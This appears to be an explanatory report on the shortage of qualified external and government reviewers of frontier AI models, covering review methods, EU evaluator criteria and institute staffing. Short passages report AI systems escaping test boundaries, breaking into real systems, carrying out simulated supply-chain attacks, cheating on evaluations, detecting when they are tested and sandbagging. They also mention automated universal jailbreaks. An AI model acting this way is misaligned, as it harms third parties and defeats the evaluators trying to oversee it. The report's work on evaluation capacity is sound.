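# Supply of qualified external and government reviewers of frontier AI models

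## What an external review of a frontier AI model is

An external review of a frontier AI model is an examination of one of the most capable general-purpose AI models by people who do not work for the company that built it. Reviewers test what the model can do, try to defeat its protections, look for behaviour its developer did not intend, and check the company's written argument that the model is safe. They work for government institutes, non-profit and commercial evaluation organisations, and universities. In most cases, they can examine a model before its public release only because its developer has agreed.

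Which models count as frontier models changes as the field advances. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of AI companies, includes general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) focused on a narrower group in its first year. It said in October 2024 that it had concentrated on systems likely to match or surpass the best then in existence. A wider definition increases the number of reviews needed.

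### Generations and releases

A generation is a newly trained or substantially retrained model that succeeds an earlier one. A release is the moment a company makes a model available to customers or the public. A generation can exist long before its release. On July 15, 2026, the cut-off date for Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that August, the company's most capable model was not available to any customer. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, called it Model 2 and rated it slightly more capable overall than its Claude Mythos 5. A reviewer who examined models only at release would have missed it. Training also produces checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model at successive stages, and a company can use one internally while training continues.

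A model can also cause harm before it is released. Brundage and colleagues point out that harm can arise from a model that no outsider ever uses, and AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) places the newer risks "earlier, during AI development itself". In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, on their own during safety testing, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, has argued that external deployment is "no longer the important barrier for harm".

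### What the reviewers do

A capability test measures what a model can do when somebody wants it to. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a typical case, AISI's test of Mythos 5's hacking ability. The model faced a capture-the-flag challenge, in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI ran the test 43 times, with internet access on and Anthropic's cyber safeguards off. A poor score means little until the testers have done elicitation, which is finding the prompts, tools and settings that bring out a model's full ability. AISI has found that raising the limit on an AI agent's computing power changes its measured capability. It also found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so somebody has to check what the model did as well as its score.

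In a safeguard test, reviewers try to get past a model's active protections. In February 2026 AISI published an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks, which are inputs that defeat a model's protections across many different requests. The technique works against the best defended systems. Developers can also filter dangerous material out of the training data as a safeguard. AISI examined biological models whose weights anyone can download and found that this filtering worked well, but that further training might undo the effect.

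Reviewers also test for misaligned behaviour, meaning actions by a model that nobody sanctioned. AISI reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) more often than OpenAI's earlier models. The Mythos 5 hacking test produced similar evidence by accident, when the model went beyond the exercise in nine of the 43 runs and took actions that affected real people and organisations. The safeguards were off and the task was hacking, so this rate is no guide to ordinary use. Lawrence Chan, formerly a researcher at the non-profit evaluation organisation METR, told Axios that models can increasingly detect when they are being evaluated, which makes it hard for testers to know how they would behave unwatched.

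Checking a safety case is mostly reading and arguing. A safety case, as AISI uses the term, is an organised argument that an AI system is safe in the specific setting where a company trains or uses it. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI said that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and that full safety cases were still something to build towards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* gives an idea of the form. Its argument about misalignment rests on eight numbered claims, several of which have sub-claims. For instance, it claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and that severe misalignment of a pervasive and unknown kind is very unlikely. A reviewer has to judge whether the evidence supports each claim, and then whether the claims together support the conclusion.

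METR has done several such checks on Anthropic. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk of sabotage as very low but not fully negligible, and Anthropic published METR's independent review alongside it. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of the automated research section in Anthropic's February report. The second version covered changes that METR expected Anthropic to make to the public text. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, agreed that catastrophic risk was low but said it was plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

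Such checks vary considerably in depth. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked solely from Anthropic's internal report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed its publication but did not. Brundage and colleagues want a more thorough check, which they call an audit. Outsiders with deep access to non-public information would verify a company's safety claims and measure its systems and practices against a standard.

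Most outside testing so far has been done before release and through external interfaces. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, object that the risks depend on how developers use and govern their models internally. They propose continuous assessments by outsiders with employee-like access, who would publish detailed reports at least quarterly. Anthropic has begun to try something similar. According to a Japanese news report (Akinai, 2026), it announced in October 2026 that it had given a METR team company hardware, a place to work, and nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessors.

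### Who does the testing for governments

Government testing began around the AI Safety Summit that the United Kingdom hosted on November 1 and 2, 2023. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) records that ministers had encouraged AI companies to publish their safety policies before the summit. AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, opened that November and had begun testing models before release by February 2024. The United States founded a similar institute, and late in 2024 the two jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The American institute, part of the Commerce Department, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count similar organisations in ten other countries, and the EU AI Office enforces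 the EU's rules for general-purpose models. Under the White House's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners, but the order does not require them to submit a model or obtain a licence.

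In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that this last arrangement has one official both set the standard and judge models against it, with no outside experts in a position to catch errors. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the White House had not published the voluntary testing framework it finalised in August, so outsiders cannot easily judge the details.

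### Why the number of reviewers matters more now

If AI speeds up the building of models but people still do the reviewing, reviews will fall behind development. The most detailed outside evidence on whether AI speeds up development comes from a small METR team that spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. The team examined performance data, computing and staffing figures and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to the summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

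The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 when the calculation includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot reproduce the estimate. Still, METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the following year.

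METR measured how fast models improve, not how often new ones appear. A company could use faster progress to make each new model a bigger step instead of releasing models more often. That would help reviewers less than one might hope, because a bigger step brings more new abilities to test for and makes it more likely that existing tests are too easy, which testers already complain about.

### The capacity argument

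The worry about reviewers can be laid out as an argument with six premises.

1. Each generation of a frontier model needs an independent review.
2. A review takes many hours of skilled work, and some minimum of calendar time however many people share the work.
3. Few people have the skill, the independence and the access to do it.
4. This pool of reviewers grows slowly.
5. New generations may come much faster than they do now.
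6. Nothing multiplies what one reviewer can do by enough to make up the difference.

If all six hold, companies will skip some reviews, reviewers will do less thorough ones, or developers will have to wait for reviewers, so the speed of review will limit the pace of AI development.

The part about labour is simple arithmetic. Suppose developers produce *g* generations a year and a proper review of each takes *h* reviewer-hours. Suppose also that the pool holds *n* reviewers, that each has *w* hours a year for this work, and that better methods multiply the output of an hour by *m*. Every generation can get its full review only if

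*n* × *w* × *m* ≥ *g* × *h*.

If *g* doubles and nothing else changes, a pool that was just large enough can give each generation only half the hours it needs. But the argument depends on how large each quantity is. A tenfold rise in *m* would cancel a tenfold rise in *g*, and if today's pool had a lot of spare capacity, even a fast rise in *g* would cause no shortage for a while.

Hiring more reviewers does not shorten the calendar time a review needs. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a LessWrong post, proposes that companies file each checkpoint's digital fingerprint with an auditor, then wait a fixed number of days before using the checkpoint internally for anything except safety testing. The wait would start at ten days and might rise to 90, partly because some problems of more capable models are hard to bring out in a short test.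 Training could continue during the wait. If a review takes longer than the gap between two model generations, the reviewed model will already have a successor by the time the review ends, unless the developer holds the successor back.

Some reviews are already thin, but this does not prove that qualified reviewers are in short supply. Testers told Axios that they sometimes get days with a model where they used to get weeks, and that they often share one connection with a usage cap. Chan's explanation is that companies give access voluntarily, so evaluators have to stay on good terms with them. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that AISI would not get to test new models from either company. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that AISI has no legal power to insist. More reviewers would not solve either problem, so a shortage has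 to be shown with separate evidence. The following sections test the argument's premises one by one.

The first premise is partly a judgement about what ought to happen, and one can reasonably want less review. A retrained model that barely differs from its predecessor may not need another full review. The rule annawang proposes would apply to a family of models only once one of its checkpoints is substantially more capable than the last model to complete the wait. Brundage and colleagues propose to review matters that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, periodically, have reviewers return after a major change or a serious incident, and use automated monitoring for the parts that change quickly. Since Anthropic's *Risk Report* covers several models in one argument, a reviewer can check much of the reasoning once for all of them.

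Old findings apply to new models only up to a point, though. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. GPT-6 Astra did worse than its predecessors in AISI's supply-chain simulations, and a reviewer who had carried over the earlier models' results would have missed this. The premise therefore holds in a weaker form, in which every generation needs enough independent work to establish how it differs from the last one, and a full review where the difference is large. In the arithmetic above, this lowers the average *h* and leaves *g* unchanged.

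## Who counts as a qualified reviewer

A qualified reviewer of a frontier model is competent and independent, and has the standing to obtain evidence. A competent reviewer can do at least one part of the review well. An independent reviewer's income and position do not depend on the review's findings. A reviewer has standing if a contract, a law or the developer's goodwill gives them access to the models, documents and interviews that the work requires.

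Many people meet one or two of these conditions. An AI company's own safety staff are competent and can see the evidence, but the company employs them. An accountant with no ties to the AI industry is independent but probably could not tell a good capability test from a bad one. A lawyer at a regulator can have standing without technical skill. The EU AI Office has had the power to enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026, and Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that it sent companies its first formal requests for information three weeks later. Someone with technical skill still has to judge the companies' answers.

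A reviewer can also lose standing without losing any expertise. AISI cannot require companies to give it access, so if a company withheld its next model, AISI would be unable to review it despite having just as many skilled staff.

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the frontier developers' industry body, credits outside assessors with independent methods and specialised expertise, but regards their work as a complement to internal safety processes, not a replacement. Independence can conflict with both expertise and access. Working at a frontier developer is one of the best ways to learn how to test frontier models, so a strict rule on independence excludes some of the most competent people. Where developers grant access voluntarily, a reviewer who is too critical may not get it again.

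### Why the unit of supply is a team

A full review needs at least eight kinds of skill. Machine learning engineers run the model at scale and fix software bugs that make it look weaker than it is. Elicitation is partly a separate skill, because it takes experience to know which tools and prompts work best with a particular model. Cyber security specialists build simulated networks and judge whether an attack would work against a real one. Biologists and chemists judge whether an answer would help someone make a weapon. They may also run uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without a model's help.

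Alignment researchers design situations that would reveal misbehaviour, and try to work out whether the model has noticed it is being tested. Someone also has to read the transcripts, the often very long records of what an AI agent did during a task, to catch any cheating. Whoever checks a safety case needs auditing experience to know which records to request, how to interview staff, and how to word a conclusion that doesn't go beyond the evidence.

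The eighth skill is statistics, and AISI's test of Mythos 5 shows why reviewers need it. The model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 11% to 35%, so a reviewer who measured 15% for the next model over a similar number of runs could not conclude that it was safer. The interval also applies only to this challenge, and the rate on other tasks could be quite different.

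Hardly anyone has all eight skills, so the capacity arithmetic has to hold for each skill separately. For every skill *i*, the condition is

*n*ᵢ × *w*ᵢ × *m*ᵢ ≥ *g* × *h*ᵢ,

where *n*ᵢ is the number of reviewers with that skill and *h*ᵢ is the hours of it that one review takes. Suppose a review takes 400 hours of biology and the biologists in the pool can give 2,000 hours a year between them. Then only five generations a year can get a full biology test, however many engineers are free. Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting and consortia where a single organisation lacks some of the expertise. This would let several teams share a scarce specialist, but it would not add any hours to the specialist's year.

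A person therefore counts as a qualified reviewer if they are expert in at least one of these skills, work in a team that covers the rest of what the review needs, and have independence and standing with respect to the model under review. This means that someone can be qualified to review one developer's models but not another's.

### What the EU requires

The most detailed official definition is in the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The code is voluntary. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act's obligations for models with systemic risk, which roughly means the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. A signatory must test its model itself and also have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test it. The requirement applies risk by risk,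 and the code names four risks that every signatory must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and accidents
- loss of control over a model
- large-scale cyber attacks
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour.

To be qualified, evaluators need significant expertise in the particular risk, as well as skill and experience in evaluating models. They also need suitable information security and must agree to protect any commercial secrets the work exposes them to. To be independent, they must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company or its subsidiaries and associates. They must also reach their conclusions free from the company's control, with contractual safeguards and conflict-of-interest policies to support this.

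The code's indicative qualifications for members of an evaluation team are fairly modest. A PhD, recognised publications or equivalent research or engineering experience is enough. A person can also qualify by having designed a published evaluation method that is peer-reviewed or widely used, or by having worked for three years in a directly relevant field, or having comparable experience if the field is new. Many thousands of people presumably meet one of these tests. The requirements for the team as a whole are harder to meet, because it must combine technical expertise with knowledge of the risk and also be independent and secure.

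The code also requires a signatory to give its external evaluators adequate access, information, computing power and time. It gives 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods. The signatory picks the evaluators, but in the report it submits on each model, it must use the qualification criteria to explain its choice to the AI Office. It must also include any available reports by the evaluators, who keep control over the publication of their findings.

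A company may go without an external evaluator in two situations. One is when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already been through the full risk assessment or was on the market before the code. To qualify, the company must not foresee any materially different way the harm could occur. The new model must score no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible or minor differences that do not materially raise the risk, and it must have no other known differences that would materially raise it. A cheaper version of an existing model could well qualify. A new generation that is much better at hacking could not qualify for the risk of cyber attacks, though it might still qualify for a risk on which nothing relevant had changed.

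The other exception applies when the company looked for a qualified evaluator but failed to appoint one. It must have started its search early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified the evaluators it identified. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and justify the exception in its report to the AI Office.

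The code's drafters foresaw that evaluators might be scarce and decided that scarcity alone should not stop a release. A shortage of reviewers is therefore more likely to make signatories go without a review than delay a model. A company could abuse this by offering terms that few evaluators would accept and then reporting that its search had failed. Whether that would work depends on how closely the AI Office examines the justification.

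The code does not define how much expertise is "significant", or how much of an evaluator's income can come from one developer before the evaluator counts as dependent. On July 15, 2026, the AI Office presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposal for scoring external evaluators on qualification and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, which introduces the workshop report of October 21, describes the feedback as positive, with some questions and concerns. Participants suggested clarifications to the scoring system and criteria for scoring financial and management independence. The workshop report gives the AI Office's current views, which may change, so the EU does not yet have a settled threshold.

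The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) for the workshop gives some idea of the experience the AI Office values. It lists in-depth evaluations of what models can do, what they tend to do and how well their safeguards work, including uplift studies and tests with white-box access (access to a model's weights or internal activity). But people could also be invited for influential writing about AI governance, so an invitation doesn't prove that someone can run a test. The call does not cover the requirements for the AI Act's scientific panel or for independent experts whom the Commission may appoint to evaluate a model, so a person might qualify for one of these roles and not another.

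### How much a review can conclude

Whether someone is qualified also depends on how strong a conclusion the review is meant to support. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this explicit.

AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. For example, they might conclude that a model lacks some dangerous ability, provided the company gave them the right model and described it accurately. AAL-2 requires auditors to use more non-public information, rely less on the company's word, and look at risks across the whole company. They can then draw some conclusions about how the company manages risk, including for unreleased models.

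At AAL-3 and AAL-4, auditors would rely on fewer assumptions than at lower levels and examine the full range of relevant systems, internal processes and risks. Only AAL-4 would let them rule out materially significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues think that audits of frontier AI should start at AAL-1, and that the leading few developers should aim to reach AAL-2 soon. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 infeasible for now, for both technical and organisational reasons.

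When METR reviewed Anthropic's argument about misalignment in high-stakes settings, the reviewers had only Anthropic's internal report to go on, so they could have missed anything that was wrong or missing in it. More expertise would have helped only a little, because checking the report would have required other evidence, such as training records, figures on how the company uses its computing power, and interviews with staff.

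The size of the reviewer pool depends on the assurance level. AAL-2 calls for examining a company's governance, and someone who is very good at capability tests may have no experience of that. At AAL-3 and AAL-4 the pool is effectively empty because the methods are not ready.

### Four hard cases

The EU code rules out evaluators that depend financially on the developer, but being paid to test a developer's model does not by itself disqualify an evaluator. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, is more specific. The signatories want evaluators to keep full editorial control and accept no payment that depends on their findings. They also want no frontier developer to own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it.

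An evaluator with a flat fee and many other clients could meet all of this, but there are few potential clients. The chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under the systemic-risk rules, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. A company that only does evaluations could easily come to depend on two or three of them for its income. Even with a flat fee, it would then have a reason to be agreeable, because it would want the next contract. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and they call for urgent work on other ways to pay for audits.

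A former employee who still holds shares in the developer may be among the most competent reviewers available, but would lose money if a bad finding lowered the share price. Assigning them to a rival's model does not solve the problem, because they could then gain from a harsh finding. They should not count as independent for any leading frontier model until they have sold the shares. Even then, Brundage and colleagues would impose a cooling-off period on people who move between industry and audit roles, in either direction. These rules are reasonable, but they temporarily remove experienced people from the pool.

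A cyber security expert with no background in machine learning does not qualify alone. Such an expert might test a model without proper elicitation and take its poor score as proof that it cannot hack. An engineer who knows only machine learning could overrate a model because of an attack that any competent defender would stop. The two can do the work together, and the EU code allows a team to combine its members' expertise, so both should count as qualified when they work as a team.

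A strong academic with an ordinary customer account is competent and independent but lacks standing. They can attack a released model's safeguards and publish what they find, but they cannot examine an unreleased model or see what a released one can do without its safeguards. The EU code would help somewhat by requiring signatories, after release, to give an adequate number of independent external evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safety mitigations. This requirement does not apply if the model counts as similarly safe or safer. Signatories must also publish their criteria for choosing among applicants. An academic who gets this access becomes a qualified reviewer of released models. Until then, it is better to count them as a potential reviewer, since a change in access could qualify them without any training.

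### The dispute over credentials

Formal credentials would spare companies and regulators from having to judge every reviewer from scratch. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, concluded that independent evaluations presented as audits will need criteria for both the auditors and the audits. Brundage and colleagues propose a tiered accreditation programme with endorsements for specialties, and a non-profit body that could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

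The objection to accreditation is that there are already too few reviewers. Faveri, Auld and Renckens (2024) wrote in *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom* that demand for AI audits far exceeded the supply of auditors, and that competition for credentialed auditors could make audits slower and more expensive. They were writing about AI audits in general, two and a half years ago, so this is only indirect evidence about frontier models today. But if accreditation excluded a third of the pool, the remaining reviewers would each have to do 50% more work to complete the same number of reviews.

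That overstates the loss if the people excluded were bad at the job, since a poor review can be worse than none if others rely on it. The loss depends on how many competent people a scheme excludes by mistake, and therefore on how well the credential reflects the skill. Faveri and colleagues mention two early certificates, one in AI governance from an association of privacy professionals and one in auditing AI and algorithms. Neither subject has much to do with bringing out a frontier model's hacking ability. Faveri and colleagues also point out that training schemes depend on audit standards, which are still immature for frontier models.

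If credentials are left to the market, Faveri and colleagues expect rival certifiers to compete on price and speed, which could lower the quality of training and oversight. They want governments to set a minimum level of competence that every certifier must require. Such a minimum should exclude fewer good reviewers than a demanding licence would, but it gives less assurance about the best ones.

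If the EU's AI Office set the bar so high that hardly any evaluators passed, more companies could truthfully report that they had found nobody qualified and release their models without external evaluation. New evaluators would have particular trouble qualifying, because the code requires experience in evaluating models, and the relevant experience is hard to get without access to them. They can practise on models with public weights, but these are usually less capable than the models that most need review.

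Scores may work better than a pass or fail, especially if the AI Office gives a separate score for each risk. A group that scored well on cyber attacks and badly on biology could still test the model's hacking ability, and the company would have to find other reviewers for biology.

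## How many reviewers governments have

Governments publish little about how many reviewers they have. A few institutes give their total staff, and fewer say how many are technical. The capacity argument depends on a still smaller number, which counts only time spent reviewing frontier models and has to be estimated.

### The United Kingdom

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has the largest team for which there are good figures. According to *Director AISI*, its job advertisement from June 2026, it employs about 200 people across research, engineering, policy, operations, delivery and national security, of whom over 100 are technical. AISI does not give a number for each function.

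The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) gave a much lower figure in May, "roughly 100 employees". The newspaper was probably counting only technical staff, since AISI's website lists "100+" of them. The figure of 200 is better for total staff because it is official and explicitly covers the whole institute.

AISI's technical staff work on many subjects, so not all of them are available to test each new model. AISI lists seven examples of its research areas: cyber misuse, safeguards, alignment, control, autonomy, human influence and societal resilience. It also has a chemistry and biology team. If it divided 100 people evenly among these eight areas, each would have about a dozen, though the real teams surely differ in size.

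AISI has £66 million a year, or about £330,000 per staff member, though the money presumably pays for much besides salaries. In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a further £120 million for AISI's testing, research and work on technical standards. This came after the June staff count, so any staff it pays for would be on top of that number.

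In July 2026 Andy Burnham's new government broke up the science and technology department that had housed AISI and moved the institute to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* quotes Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the Lords, warning that any such reorganisation takes 12 months, or three generations of frontier models. The move did not by itself remove any reviewers, but it probably took up some of the managers' time.

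### The United States

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July, puts its funding for this year at about $15 million because CAISI also has a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. Transformer therefore describes AISI's funding as almost six times CAISI's.

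The best available evidence of CAISSI's headcount is Transformer's statement that AISI has "more than three times its staff". CAISSI therefore has fewer than 67 people if AISI has 200, or fewer than 34 if Transformer was using the lower figure of 100 for AISI.

As a rough check, at AISI's £330,000 (about $440,000) per employee, a budget of $15 million would pay for 34 people and $10 million for 23. CAISI could employ more if it spent less per person than AISI on computing and grants, so a total of 30 to 60 seems plausible. It is also unclear who counts as staff, because NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, invited experts to join as guest researchers as well as through federal hiring (*Express Interest in Working With CAISI*).

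The Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, then CAISSI in 2026. In April 2026, the White House removed the center's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's antipathy towards Anthropic. Burns' replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since doubled as acting director.

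CAISI also became less visible. In May, the Commerce Department took down a section of its website about agreements to test models from xAI, Google and Microsoft. Transformer reports that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. However, NIST lists a completed assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on June 16, so the halt may have begun after that assessment, or the administration may have made an exception for a Chinese model. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped, and ABC News found in November that they had not resumed.

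The silence makes it hard to tell how much testing CAISSI does. Transformer's sources said that it was still testing frontier models. It has some well-regarded researchers, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work on OpenAI's models. But Transformer found that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models credited several vulnerabilities to AISI and none to CAISSI. CAISSI may have done less testing, or it may have passed its findings only to other parts of the government.

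The White House has taken a larger part in running CAISSI. On October 12, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, the Commerce Secretary had reportedly invited both men to co-manage CAISSI. In November, two former government officials told the Associated Press, whose article ABC News carried, that CAISSI officials would report informally to a White House office under a new arrangement.

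Critics fear that the White House could change or bury findings that the AI industry dislikes. Supporters of the arrangement think it could bring CAISI more influence and money. The more immediate problem for the number of reviewers is that three people would be 5% to 10% of a staff of 30 to 60, and senior people are usually the hardest to replace.

These figures leave out the National Security Agency, which runs the classified hacking tests under the June executive order. The number of people who do this work is not public. There may be many of them, and they may be very good at it, but they cover only one kind of risk.

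### The European Union

The EU AI Office has more staff than CAISSI, but most of them don't work on the safety of frontier models. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, told a member of the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Most people in the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cyber security.

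Stan (2026) reported on July 28, in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, that the evaluation unit had 36 staff. The difference might come from people leaving, vacant posts that only one count included, or a slightly different definition of the unit. Either count leads to a similar estimate. If a majority of the 36 to 40 people are technical, the unit has at least about 20 technical staff and perhaps as many as 40.

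The EU's cyber security agency also supports the Commission, and Anthropic has offered the agency access to its Mythos model. The agency's staff could add some hacking expertise, but it is unclear how many would work on a model review.

### Other countries

Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries with similar organisations, but the little that is known about these organisations suggests that their combined workforce is not large.

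South Korea's institute has over 30 staff, according to *AI Safety Institute Landscape*, an unsigned web page. The page also gives the institute's budget as 10 to 20 million won a year, which would not pay one researcher's salary, so at least one of its figures is badly wrong. Its figures for other countries are therefore only a rough guide. They are S$10 million a year for Singapore, C$50 million over five years for Canada, and 200 million rupees for India.

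At AISI's level of spending per employee, the Singaporean and Canadian budgets would each support fewer than 20 people. India's would support about five if it covered a single year, or more at Indian salaries. Canada's programme also includes research on AI in legal systems and on linguistic equality, which is not closely related to testing frontier models for dangerous abilities.

France created its institute, INESIA, in January 2025, and the national testing laboratory LNE takes part in its evaluations. Australia announced an institute in November 2025 and opened it in 2026. Germany and the United Kingdom issued a joint statement on AI safety and security in June 2026, but it doesn't show how many people Germany has for the work. The New York Times lists Japan and China among the countries with institutes like AISI. Reliable staff figures for these five countries are hard to find, and China's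 staff could be large. Chinese government reviewers would be most useful for Chinese models, since American developers are unlikely to give them early access.

Access is a problem for friendlier governments too. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April, AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States that could test it. Skilled evaluators in Seoul or Ottawa who have to wait for a model's release are until then potential reviewers of it, as defined earlier.

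### Why headcount overstates review capacity

Even the technical staff of these institutes spend much of their time on work other than reviewing models. The AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*, a recruitment notice for its cyber and autonomous systems team, lists typical tasks such as building a simulated network for hacking tests, testing a model before release, investigating whether a model cheated, and answering a research question about models with public weights. The chemistry and biology team studies both what models can do and how well safeguards work. Its members include virologists, bacteriologists, behavioural scientists and software engineers, so only some of them have the skills for any one part of a review.

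AISI also does research that is not about any particular new model. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) lists a study of AI persuasion with over 76,000 participants, new statistical methods for evaluations, and several software tools that governments, companies and academics use. AISI's Alignment Project has awarded over £27 million to more than 60 research teams. Its grant and research programmes together attracted thousands of proposals, which people with technical knowledge have to read.

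AISI also spends time advising the government. In 2025 it ran exercises and briefings to prepare officials for new AI capabilities. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, was also the prime minister's AI adviser. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced in September 2026 that she would be security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce as well. Parliament wants AISI's time too. The same month, the House of Commons' Business and Trade Committee complained that AISI had taken almost two months to answer its request for a meeting, and had then offered a date when the committee's members were unavailable.

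Foreign governments also take up staff time. In April, Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, said that many countries wanted to learn from AISI, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). AISI helped to launch an international network of institutes and has agreed to work more closely with its Australian counterpart. This may give other countries better reviewers later, but for now it means meetings and travel for people who could otherwise be testing models.

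CAISSI's list of duties is even less focused on reviewing American frontier models. Slides from NIST (2026), presented in March, give the centre five focus areas:

- supporting the spread and adoption of AI in the US economy
- shaping international conditions in favour of American AI
- tracking competition with China
- supporting the secure deployment of American AI
- protecting American AI from adversaries.

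A review of a new American model would fit best under secure deployment. In April, CAISSI's evaluators were working on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. That work helps the government understand a competitor but does not review the newest American systems. According to NIST, CAISSI also agreed to help the agency that handles much federal purchasing with AI evaluations. Contractors do some of the work. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a test of AI's risks in chemistry that came out of a partnership with the company Scale.

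At the EU's unit, enforcement takes staff time away from review. The AI Office can now demand documents, carry out evaluations, request access to models and seek fines of up to 3% of a company's global turnover, so its technical staff are likely to spend many hours on companies' paperwork. Some of that work is review, such as reading a safety case, but checking whether a company has filed the right documents is not.

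Some research supports reviews, so not all of it should be subtracted from review capacity. AISI's experiments with detecting sandbagging, which is when a model hides its abilities during a test, make later reviews more reliable. A good simulated network can be used to test many models. An institute can also move people from research to testing when an important model arrives, which may help to explain how AISI published its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model. Moving staff shortens that review, but it doesn't increase the total staff hours available in a year, and the postponed research still has to be done.

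### An estimate of full-time reviewers

The table gives the documented figures. "Testers" means staff who mainly evaluate models, as far as the figures separate them from other staff.

| Government | Total staff | Technical staff | Testers | Budget | Date and source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom (AISI) | about 200 | over 100 | unknown | £66m a year | June 2026, AI Security Institute; budget, AISI |
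| United States (CAISSI) | fewer than 67, inferred | unknown | unknown | $10m a year, about $15m in 2026 with a loan | July 2026, Transformer; November 2026, ABC News |
| EU (AI Office) | over 140 | most of the safety unit's 40 or so | 36 in the evaluation unit | unknown | mid-2026, Pisonero Hernández; July 2026, Stan |
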